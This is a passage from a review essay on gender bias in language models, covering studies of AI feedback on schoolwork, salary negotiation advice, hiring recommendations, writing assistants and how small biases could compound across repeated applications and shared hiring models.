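The group with the neutral assistant had the smallest agency gap, even smaller than the group without AI. This was mainly because men's scores were lower, while women's hardly changed. With only about 20 essays per gender in each group, the difference could also be due to chance. The rates of stereotypical jobs didn't differ significantly between these two groups either.

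The label "neutral" is also not quite accurate, because the assistant was instructed not to be biased or suggest jobs based on gender stereotypes. The experiment didn't include an assistant without instructions about gender, which is what most students would use.

It is also unclear how much the students' own thinking changed. They could ask the assistant to write the whole plan and then edit it, so some of the bias may be in text that the assistant wrote and they kept. They were also writing about a stranger they knew only from a short biography. A student planning her own career knows much more about herself and has more reason to reject a bad suggestion.

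An ordinary assistant may pass on little gender bias. *Contaminated Collaboration* cites a 2023 experiment in which Wambsganss and colleagues gave AI suggestions to German-speaking students reviewing one another's work. The researchers found no significant gender bias in the suggestions or the students' reviews.

### Feedback on schoolwork

Teachers already use these models to comment on pupils' writing. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, cite an American survey in which one in four teachers had used generative AI to assess student work. A teacher might mention a pupil's gender without thinking, for example by writing "her essay" in the request.

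*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested four models on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. The models wrote feedback on each essay several times, with a different description of the pupil each time. Feedback for pupils described as female contained more personal and emotional language, such as "love", "empathy" and "feel", while feedback for pupils described as male focused more on evidence and reasoning. GPT-3.5 suggested that one pupil write about how community service benefits "girls like us".

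To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words that most distinguished feedback for girls from feedback for boys. Out of every 1,000 words they counted, about 67 came from this list when the prompt described the pupil as female, 61 when it gave no gender and 57 when it described the pupil as male. Gender had the smallest effect of any pupil characteristic they tested. Describing a pupil as Black, unmotivated or still learning English changed the feedback much more.

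Even these figures probably overstate the gender effect. The researchers chose the 20 words because their use differed by gender in this feedback, then counted them in the same feedback, so the selection itself produced some of the difference. Names alone had weaker and less consistent effects than stating a pupil's gender or race.

Tan and colleagues suspect that girls get more praise and less useful criticism. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, notes that human teachers sometimes soften criticism of students from certain backgrounds because they don't want to seem unfair or discouraging. Lead author Mei Tan told the site that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". The researchers didn't give the feedback to pupils, so the study can't show whether either kind would improve their writing or change how they saw their abilities.

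Some models' feedback doesn't change significantly with a pupil's stated gender. Du and colleagues gave six models another 600 essays and described each essay's writer as John from a boys' school, Emily from a girls' school or Alex from a mixed school. They used embeddings to measure how much the meaning of the feedback changed. The effect was small in GPT-5 mini, medium in GPT-4o mini and large in Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no significant effect.

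This method detects any change in the feedback, whether or not it matters. Part of the shift could come from harmless differences, such as a model addressing the pupil as John or Emily. The prompts also changed the type of school along with the pupil's gender, so some of the difference could be due to the school.

In a second experiment, Du and colleagues left out the author's gender and instead changed the gender of people in the essays, for example by turning "he" into "she" and "cowboys" into "cowgirls". Replacing male words with female ones changed the feedback significantly in all six models, but the reverse generally did not. The two halves of the experiment used different essays, which may explain some of this difference. Changing the gender of an essay's characters is also different from changing the gender of its author.

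The two feedback studies have conflicting results on how models address girls. Du and colleagues found more controlling language, such as "you must", with female cues, and more language that left the choice to the student, such as "you could explore", with male cues. Tan and colleagues, however, found more tentative words, such as "consider" and "may", in feedback for girls. The studies used different models, essays and prompts, so it isn't safe to assume either pattern in a classroom tool.

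### Marks

A biased mark could do more harm than a biased comment, because schools and universities use grades to decide who can take a course. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the student's profile. The review lists race, economic status and educational background as causes of the differences, but not gender.

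In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark more than 5,000 essays by American pupils without telling it the writers' gender. In a separate task, they asked it to guess each writer's gender from the essay alone. When it gave an answer, it was right 86% to 96% of the time, depending on the essay topic. Removing names may therefore not be enough to hide a pupil's gender from a marking tool.

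A model may recognise a pupil's gender without using it in marking. The main bias Yang and colleagues report concerns pupils' first language. On some topics, GPT-4o made larger marking errors for non-native speakers when it had correctly identified them as non-native. They also cite an earlier study by Yancey and colleagues, which found no significant difference by gender in GPT-4's marking bias.

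Comparing marks for real girls and boys is harder than comparing marks for two versions of the same essay, because the girls' and boys' writing may differ in quality. Yang and colleagues therefore treated marks from trained human raters as correct. If those raters favoured one gender, a model with the same bias would look fair.

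## Do women and men get different advice on pay, promotion and other decisions?

In several tests, language models have recommended that women ask employers for lower salaries than equally qualified men. The gap was nearly $16,000 a year in one recent model but under $2,000 in another. It was much smaller when the model's only information about the user came from earlier chats, and in one such test the advice favoured women. Recent models show no clear gender difference in their advice on loans or medical priority, and researchers have hardly tested advice on promotion.

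These are all examples of decision support, in which a model gives advice and a person decides. The person asking may be the one affected, such as a woman preparing to negotiate her pay, or may be judging someone else, such as a manager writing an appraisal. A woman can check advice about her own pay against published salaries or ask a colleague, but she will probably never see any bad advice her manager gets about her.

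### Salary negotiation

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, the October 2026 study mentioned at the start. In the first of its two experiments, the researchers wrote open-ended questions modelled on those that experienced professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach. The user stated a gender, an age (35 or 45) and a job (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant). Across 6,000 queries, the recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men than for women, and it was higher for men in every combination of job and age.

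The second experiment signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. The gap in favour of men was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averaged $5,820 across all four models. Without Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average would be about $2,500, close to the result of the first experiment.

The models also suggested different things to negotiate besides salary. In the first experiment, they mentioned standard benefits such as health insurance about equally often to women and men. But 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. The prompts contained no information about children or what the person wanted from a job.

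In the second experiment, the models ranked a fixed list of 25 terms by priority. The odds of the models ranking remote or hybrid work higher were 2.32 times as high for women as for men, and the odds for parental leave were 2.26 times as high. The models ranked company shares and relocation help higher for men. The researchers also asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (a correlation of 0.71).

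This advice could harm men too, since a father who relied on it might never ask about parental leave. The experiments can't show how often either harm happens, because nobody used the advice in a real negotiation.

### Why a knowledge test can miss the problem

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gave the same models three kinds of task and showed that a model can look fair on one and biased on another.

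In the first, four models answered 1,800 multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects. The researchers told each model that it was a woman or a man, or that it belonged to one of several ethnic or migrant groups, and checked whether its accuracy changed. Only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, and 2 were still significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The second task assigned a gender to the user instead of the model. The user proposed an answer to a question and asked whether it was right. Wherever the difference was significant, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, including wrong ones. This could count as bias in favour of women, although being told that a wrong answer is right doesn't help them.

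The third task was to recommend a starting salary for junior and senior jobs in Denver, in five fields including law and medicine. The recommended salary was sometimes substantially lower for women than for men. Of all 400 comparisons between groups, 27.8% were significant. Only 40 of the 400 compared women with men, and the rest compared ethnic groups or types of migrant, so the 27.8% figure doesn't show how often gender changed the advice.

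Gender is more likely to affect a model's salary advice than its multiple-choice answers. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, and a model that knows it will usually give it whatever the persona. Many salaries are reasonable for the same job, so a weak association between men and higher pay can change the figure the model suggests. A dollar figure also reveals small shifts that would be invisible in a choice between A, B, C and D. The multiple-choice task also had the model play a woman, which is a poor test of how it would treat a woman asking for advice.

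### How a model can learn a user's gender

A user's gender can affect the advice even if the user never states it. Some chatbots have a memory feature that saves details from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads with each new question. If a woman gives her name while drafting a letter, the chatbot may still have it weeks later when she asks about her salary.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) imitates chatbot memory by placing a saved note with the user's name, race or gender before a question. It compares these notes with cues from dialect and earlier chats, and finds that conclusions about personalization and bias depend on which cue is used. Memory can also affect tasks unrelated to work. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that adding a stored user profile significantly changed the performance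 of 11 of 15 models on questions about emotions, usually for the worse.

A model might also guess gender from the way someone writes. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested this in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* by adding a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers knew the users' genders but gave the models only the conversations. Llama 3 and Qwen3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men with the same qualifications, the opposite of the negotiation study's result.

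*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) largely repeated this test with three other open models. The gender differences in recommended salary were statistically significant but only around $100, while recommendations after two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the salary much better than the user's gender did. For example, one model recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches.

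The models were also poor at guessing gender. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, identified the user's gender correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for always guessing the most common gender.

These two studies seem to disagree about how much users' identities matter, partly because they measured different things. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that a model would answer "yes" or "no", which can shift from 80% to 75% without changing the answer a user sees. In some subject areas, they found significant differences by gender or ethnicity in over half the questions. Neplenbroek and colleagues counted the answers the models actually gave. Outside the salary questions, at most 2 answers in 50 differed on average, even between the most distinct groups.

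A saved name may affect salary advice more than writing style does. In the negotiation study, names and pronouns changed the recommendation by thousands of dollars, while ordinary conversations produced gender gaps of around $100. The studies used different models and jobs, which could explain part of the difference.

### When the wording of a request changes the reply

*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins University, found that the wording of requests affected the responses, but names did not. Van Koevering and Field collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version used language that earlier research associates with women, such as "maybe", "we", "lovely" and "isn't it?". The other was more direct and used "I" instead of "we".

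Four models then answered both versions. Requests with women-associated language generally got replies that were easier to read and used shorter words, especially for emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies to these requests were also less formal, with emails averaging 60.2 on a formality scale, compared with 63.1 for the other version. Neither version consistently got more polite replies.

Plainer writing isn't always worse, and many readers would prefer it in a work email, but the researchers worry that colleagues might think less of the person who sends it. They checked this by having GPT-4, rather than human colleagues, compare 105 pairs of its own replies. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, quotes Van Koevering as saying that the AI judge chose the reply to the men-associated version "most of the time". But when asked which author seemed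 more competent, GPT-4 called 67 pairs a tie, chose the men-associated version in 25 and the women-associated version in 11, and gave unusable answers for the other two.

The models might simply have copied the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of replies. But this figure doesn't rule out copying, because most of the variation comes from people asking for different things. Copying could explain little of that variation and still explain much of the gap between two versions of the same request.

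It is also doubtful that the models were reacting to gender. When the researchers told them to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name, the name had virtually no effect. If the models were inferring that the user was a woman and treating her differently, a woman's name should have had some effect too. A simpler explanation is that they respond to the wording. In that case, men and women who write hesitantly would get the same plain reply, but women as a group could still be worse off if they write this way more often.

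The effect is probably smaller in everyday use. The rewritten requests combined many of these features, and human raters found the women-associated versions less realistic than the others (3.35 versus 4.33 out of 5). The four models were also fairly old or small.

### Advice to people who judge others

The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran described earlier tested models' advice on hiring, lending and triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). The models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked applications in groups of four. Only the applicants' names signalled race and gender.

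The researchers planned 36 comparisons before collecting the data, nine of them between women and men and the rest between racial groups. None was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the names. When the applications differed in quality and the models no longer ranked them all as equal, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This position bias was about twice as large as the biggest effect of race or gender on the rankings (0.094 against 0.049 standard deviations), but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that it was larger.

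These results are evidence against large gender gaps in such decisions, but some of the ranking tests could have missed differences of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The results also don't cover pay, where Gerszberg and colleagues found a gap against women in older models.

There is much less evidence about performance reviews and promotion, although a manager can easily ask a chatbot to draft an appraisal. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on whether men or women make better managers. All ten leaned towards women, by 0.16 standard deviations for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.33 for GPT-5.2. This was mainly because they rejected claims favouring men more strongly than they accepted claims favouring women. These answers may not predict what a model would recommend for a particular employee, as GPT-4's division of the workshops between Julia and Ben showed.

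Appraisals are similar to reference letters, in which older models described women as warm and men as leaders. A direct test would give a model the same record of a year's work under a woman's name and a man's, then compare the appraisals and promotions it recommended. *RupeeBias* (2026) comes close. Its scenarios about pay rises for software engineers in India vary the engineer's experience, company and performance rating. But the scenarios supply the rating, so they can't show whether a model would rate a woman's work lower than a man's.

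### Could different advice help women?

If some employers react badly when a woman asks for more money, telling her to ask for less might be good advice. The table uses invented numbers to show when this would be true. Each person has an offer of $100,000 and asks for either $110,000 or $105,000. If the employer refuses, the original offer still stands.

| | Chance of getting $110,000 | Average pay | Chance of getting $105,000 | Average pay | Better request |
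|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 70% | $107,000 | 90% | $104,500 | $110,000 |
| Woman, small penalty | 50% | $105,000 | 80% | $104,000 | $110,000 |
| Woman, large penalty | 30% | $103,000 | 80% | $104,000 | $105,000 |

With the small penalty, the woman does worse than the man but should still ask for $110,000. Asking for less makes sense only with the large penalty, where it gains her $1,000 on average.

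A model usually can't tell which kind of employer the woman is dealing with. If the employer would have treated her like the man, asking for less costs her $2,500 on average. Assuming every employer imposes either the large penalty or none, she should ask for less only if more than about 71% impose it.

Even when asking for less is her best option, following that advice leaves her with $3,000 less than the man on average, because the employer is prejudiced.

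Tailored advice is most useful when the user knows it is tailored and can reject it. A model could give a woman the same target as a man, explain that some employers react badly to women who negotiate, and help her decide how to ask. If it just gives her a lower number, she can't weigh the risk, because she doesn't know that a man would have received a higher one. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* points out that an employer can compare what it offers women and men, but a job seeker can't see the advice someone else got.

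People could defend the different priorities in a similar way. If more women than men want flexible hours, mentioning them to women first will more often be helpful. The paper replies that an average is a poor guide to what a particular woman wants when she hasn't mentioned her preferences. It also cites research by Amen Jalal suggesting that women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms differ less when people can see how much long-term pay they would lose by choosing those terms. A chatbot can ask users what they want instead of guessing. Parental leave is worth mentioning if a user says that she is pregnant or that he is about to become a father.

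The case for tailoring advice to gender is much weaker when a manager is asking, because the employer can stop acting on a prejudice that a woman may have to plan around. A model that advised a manager to offer a woman less because she would probably accept it would save the employer money at her expense.

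## Do people correct a biased recommendation or follow it?

People often follow biased recommendations, especially when they have little other reason to prefer one candidate. The most detailed experiment tested racial bias, so it provides only indirect evidence about gender. At a Danish job site, recruiters partly corrected an AI tool's bias towards men, apparently without knowing the candidates' gender.

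A biased recommendation does little allocative harm if the person who reads it rejects it. The usual safeguard is therefore to have a human make the final decision, and some laws require this.

Whether human review reduces bias depends on which recommendations the reviewer overrides. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 equally qualified women, a gap of 5 percentage points. If a reviewer ignores the tool for a random fifth of applicants and judges those fairly, the gap falls to 4 points. But if the reviewer accepts every recommended man and rejects a tenth of the recommended women, the gap grows to 9.5 points.

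### An experiment with racially biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 American adults to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified men. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. The CVs signalled race through names and memberships, such as belonging to a Black student union.

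Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI system's. These were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations copied or reversed the racial preferences of three real embedding models. The severely biased ones recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. After exclusions, 1,526 rounds remained for analysis.

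Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often white men were the majority for the better-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white men | Participants chose a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white men | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white men | 100% | 90% |
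| Moderately biased against white men | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white men | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and followed severe bias about 90% of the time. In the low-paid jobs, the figure for severe bias was about 85%.

With severe bias towards white men, a white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified candidate from the other group about 55%, which is still a very large gap. The second chance is higher than the 10% that the 90% figure might suggest, because even a participant who followed the AI had to pick one candidate from the other group.

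The design also made the AI's advice easy to accept. Participants had to leave out one of four similar men, so anyone who thought the four were equally good had no reason to disagree with the AI. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted an obviously bad suggestion.

Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white men for better-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased against white men. Participants who said the recommendations hadn't mattered to them mostly resisted severe bias that matched racial stereotypes, but not severe bias in the opposite direction. They may have found the stereotypical bias easier to spot because it was familiar.

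University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily people connect groups with ideas. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because task order had a significant effect overall but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was significant. Participants' test scores also didn't predict their choices, so if the test helped, it may simply have reminded them to think about bias.

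### How much of this applies to gender?

All the candidates were men because Wilson and Caliskan's earlier study of embedding models had found larger effects for race than for gender. People would probably follow gender-biased recommendations too. Participants followed the AI's recommendations whichever racial groups they were comparing, and whether the recommendations matched or contradicted stereotypes, so the habit doesn't seem to depend on one particular prejudice.

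The size of the effect in this experiment doesn't apply to most of the models in the yes-or-no audit described earlier. Those models showed gender gaps of under one percentage point, far smaller than even the moderate bias tested here. A reviewer who copied one of them would pass on a gap of about the same size. But a gap that small is nearly impossible to notice in a pile of 50 CVs, so it would be hard to correct.

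Researchers have tested gender more directly, with mixed results. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) summarises several of these experiments. In one, reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), people read short biographies and guessed each person's occupation with help from a gender-biased AI. When the AI was a neural network, the combined decisions were less biased than those of the people or the AI alone, but when it was a simpler model that used only which words appeared, they were more biased than those of either alone.

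Explaining an AI's recommendation can make people's decisions more stereotyped. In an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, people who saw that the AI had relied on gendered words overruled it more often, which countered stereotypes. But when the explanation highlighted words about the job, people made more stereotyped decisions than those working without AI. The explanation may have made biased recommendations seem reasonable and so easier to accept.

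Zipperling and colleagues found that participants whose own decisions were more gender-biased were more likely to rely on an AI with a gender bias than on one without. If the same is true of recruiters, human review would be least likely to correct a biased AI when the recruiters are biased themselves.

### Recruiters at a Danish job site

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI tool suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The tool was a language model that scored how well a CV matched a job ad, not a chatbot. Recruiters could look at its suggestions and then search for more candidates, or do all the searching themselves. The site hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

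The study covered 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names where candidates hadn't stated it, then calculated the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Here it is women's rate divided by men's. A ratio of 0.70 means recruiters would contact 7 women for every 10 men if the database held equal numbers of each.

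| Candidates | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| People contacted when recruiters skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| People contacted when recruiters looked at the suggestions | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – found in the recruiters' own later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters who looked at the AI's list ended up with a more balanced group than the AI had suggested, partly by choosing differently from the list and partly by searching beyond it. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the tool learned from decisions recruiters had made when they could still see names and photos. If it had learned to value something that recruiters now considered irrelevant, they could have reduced the gender bias just by looking for good candidates, without trying to correct it.

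The study is weaker evidence that recruiters do better with the AI than without it (0.85 against 0.81). Recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed before any recruiter made a choice, which could explain much of the apparent benefit.

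A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination, either, because Kaya and Bogers compared candidates with everyone in the database rather than with those qualified for each job. If Jobindex had many vacancies for engineers and few for nurses, fair recruiters would still contact fewer women. By field, recruiters contacted women at 0.59 times men's rate for electricians and 0.73 times in childcare, but 2.43 times for medical secretaries.

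These recruiters also had more freedom than the participants in the American experiment. They viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted about 23 people, so they could easily add candidates the AI had missed, which a recruiter who sees only a shortlist of five can't do.

Sometimes following the AI is fairer to women than ignoring it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports a field experiment run in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, in which people who worked in technology assessed applications for a web design job. When the assessors could see names, they scored women substantially lower than men. Hiding the names removed the gap, and so did showing scores from a commercial AI recruitment tool alongside the names.

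### Writing assistants can change what people think

A writing assistant's influence may be harder to notice than that of a hiring recommendation, which the recipient knows is a recommendation. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. It changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

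*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the study was published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and covered topics including standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes.

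*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a possible explanation. It found that people writing with an AI assistant shift from coming up with their own ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's. A manager who drafts an appraisal this way might correct anything that seems false but never think of the achievements the assistant left out.

None of these studies tested beliefs about women and men at work. People may hold gender stereotypes more firmly than opinions about standardised testing, which would make the stereotypes harder to shift in either direction. The 123-student experiment described earlier involved gender, but it measured what students wrote, not what they believed.

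Baumler and Daumé tested whether an assistant could push writers away from stereotypes. They had 414 people write short stories on their phones, 340 of them with a keyboard that suggested up to three next words. For each story, the suggestions either followed stereotypes, for example by making a doctor a man, or contradicted them. Suggestions that contradicted stereotypes sometimes led to more unstereotypical stories. But writers rejected these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones, and unstereotypical stories did not outnumber stereotypical ones in any scenario.

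Some of this resistance may reflect what people know about the world. For example, one story was about a new president, and most presidents have been men. The researchers also warned participants that accepting suggestions too quickly could affect their pay, which may have made them more independent than ordinary users. A single-word suggestion is also easy to ignore, and Baumler and Daumé cite evidence that paragraph-length suggestions influence writers' opinions more.

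Students may also resist unstereotypical career advice. Baumler and Daumé describe experiments in which people preferred gender-biased recommendations of university subjects and careers to recommendations with the bias removed. In one experiment, women showed this preference more strongly than men. Some users might therefore like a careers chatbot less after its developer removed the gender bias.

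These results seem to conflict with those of Wilson and colleagues, whose participants followed recommendations that contradicted stereotypes almost as readily as ones that matched them. The tasks may explain the difference. A writer who has already imagined the president as a man has a reason to reject "she", while someone choosing between four similar CVs may have no prior preference.

### Does AI evaluation put women off applying?

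AI can also affect who gets hired by discouraging people from applying. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) tested this with 1,191 people in the UK. Participants did mental arithmetic, then answered three questions about their motivation, strategy and performance as if applying for a job. A person, GPT-4o or a combination of the two would score their answers.

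Participants then decided whether to apply under each arrangement. Applying paid £16 to the person with the highest score in a group of four and nothing to the others, while not applying paid a guaranteed £4. Applying therefore paid more on average for anyone with more than a 25% chance of coming first.

| Who scored the application | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.4% | 33.1% |
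| A person who had seen GPT-4o's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing a person's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Replacing the human evaluator with GPT-4o lowered applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Both decreases were significant. The paper describes the effect as stronger for women, but the 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

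The fall came mainly from people who had earlier turned down the chance to compete for higher pay in the arithmetic task. Among them, applications fell by 4.2 points for women and 4.5 for men. These less competitive women would have done better than any other group. GPT-4o gave them an average score of 6.2 out of 10, although they had expected 5.9. Competitive men expected 6.8 and got 4.7.

Less competitive women who stayed out also didn't have significantly worse chances of winning than those who applied, so some of them gave up a good opportunity. But many would have lost, since only one person in four could win and GPT-4o's scores varied widely. The experiment also differs from applying for a real job, because participants risked £4 on three short answers about arithmetic.

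Avery and colleagues had found the opposite for women in the other part of their field experiment. They advertised a real web design job and told some applicants that AI would assess them and others that a hiring team would, keeping the rest of the application the same. Women were more likely to finish their applications when told that AI would assess them, and men were less likely to, which narrowed the gender gap in completion by 36%. Together with the AI scores' effect on assessors, this raised women's representation among roughly the top tenth of applicants by 160%.

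Applicants' expectations of human evaluators could explain the conflict. Surveys by Avery and colleagues suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from human recruiters in the male-dominated technology field. In the British experiment, telling participants whether evaluators would know their gender made no significant difference, so fear of discrimination probably wasn't their main concern. The studies also differed in design, as the British participants compared four arrangements side by side, while the technology applicants learned about only one.

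Irlenbusch and colleagues cite an experiment by Ip in which knowing that an algorithm might be biased deterred qualified women from applying, while using a version that ignored gender reversed the effect. Publicity about biased hiring tools could therefore discourage some women from applying even to employers whose tools are fair.

### Do people judge women more harshly for using AI?

Applicants also use AI themselves, and readers may react differently to women who do so than to men. Pringle's (2026) *Fortune* article, *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman*, reports a survey of 1,000 British adults by Zehra Chatoo, a former Meta strategist who founded the think tank Code For Good Now. One group read a CV from "Emily Clarke" and the other an identical CV from "James Clarke". Chatoo told both groups that AI had helped create the CV.

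Readers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One wrote that she couldn't even write a CV herself, while another excused James, saying he "just needed a bit of help". Young men were among those who judged Emily most harshly.

The result is plausible but far from established. The article gives relative differences without the underlying rates, so "22% more likely" could mean a rise from 50% to 61% or from 5% to 6.1%. It reports no significance tests, and no research paper appears to accompany the survey. The respondents were members of the public, not recruiters.

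The larger problem is that every reader believed AI had helped with the CV. Readers might have rated Emily lower anyway, in which case the survey found ordinary bias against women rather than a penalty for using AI. To separate the two, Chatoo would have needed two more groups who read the same CVs without hearing that AI was involved.

If the penalty is real, women who avoid AI may be making a reasonable choice. The article cites a working paper by Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School that found a gap of about 25% between men's and women's use of AI. Koning suggests that women may worry that people will think they cheated, even when their answers are right. Encouraging more women to use AI for their applications wouldn't remove that risk, but employers could reduce it by telling recruiters to judge every applicant's use of AI by the same rule.

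## Could small biases add up to structural inequality?

Small biases in language models could add up to structural inequality, but no published study appears to have traced a change in women's or men's employment or pay to such biases. Their effect could grow if an applicant faces the same small disadvantage repeatedly, if many employers use the same model, or if a model's outputs shape what later models learn, though sometimes by less than people assume.

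### Repeated applications

Suppose an employer's first filter passes 30.0% of men and 25.2% of equally qualified women. The 30% is an assumption, and the 4.8-point difference comes from the Bocconi simulation of occupations with very few women. If five such employers decide independently, the chance that all five reject an applicant is about 17% for a man (0.7⁵) and about 23% for a woman (0.748⁵).

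| Applications | Men with only rejections | Women with only rejections | Gap (points) | Women's risk compared with men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 74.8% | 4.8 | 1.07 times |
| 3 | 34.3% | 41.9% | 7.6 | 1.22 times |
| 5 | 16.8% | 23.4% | 6.6 | 1.39 times |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.5% | 2.7 | 1.94 times |

As the number of applications rises, the gap in percentage points grows at first and then shrinks, because almost everyone who applies often enough passes at least one filter. But women's risk of passing none keeps rising relative to men's. A woman would need just over six applications to match a man's chances with five.

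Bias compounds when an applicant has to pass several stages to get one job. With three stages and the same pass rates at each, 2.7% of men and 1.6% of women would get through. A woman's chances would be 41% lower than a man's, compared with 16% lower after a single stage. This assumes the later stages are as biased as the first filter, which may not be true if people conduct the interviews.

### When employers share a model

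If all five employers rely on the same decision about each applicant, they all reject the same people, including 70% of men and about 75% of women.

Sharing a decision is bad for anyone the model undervalues, whatever their gender. It raises the share of men rejected all five times from 17% to 70%, and the share of women from 23% to 75%, but the gap between men and women falls from 6.6 points to 4.8. The average number of passes stays at 1.5 for men and 1.26 for women, but with a shared decision the same people get all five.

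A model shared by many employers doesn't create a gender gap unless it is biased. But if it is, a woman can't avoid the bias by applying to another employer that uses the same model.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field if all the farmers grow the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can also hurt employers. In their model, two firms each hire one person, using either their own assessment or a more accurate shared algorithm. Each firm can do better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two hires can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own assessments, because two separate assessments contain more information than one used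 twice.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that the same people will fail more often when algorithms share components, such as training data, even if the algorithms aren't identical. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so using several of them may provide less variety than it seems to.

### Evidence from one hiring vendor

The best evidence from real hiring comes from game-based screening rather than language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between 2018 and 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained an algorithm to distinguish the game results of at least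 50 current employees from those of people chosen at random from its database.

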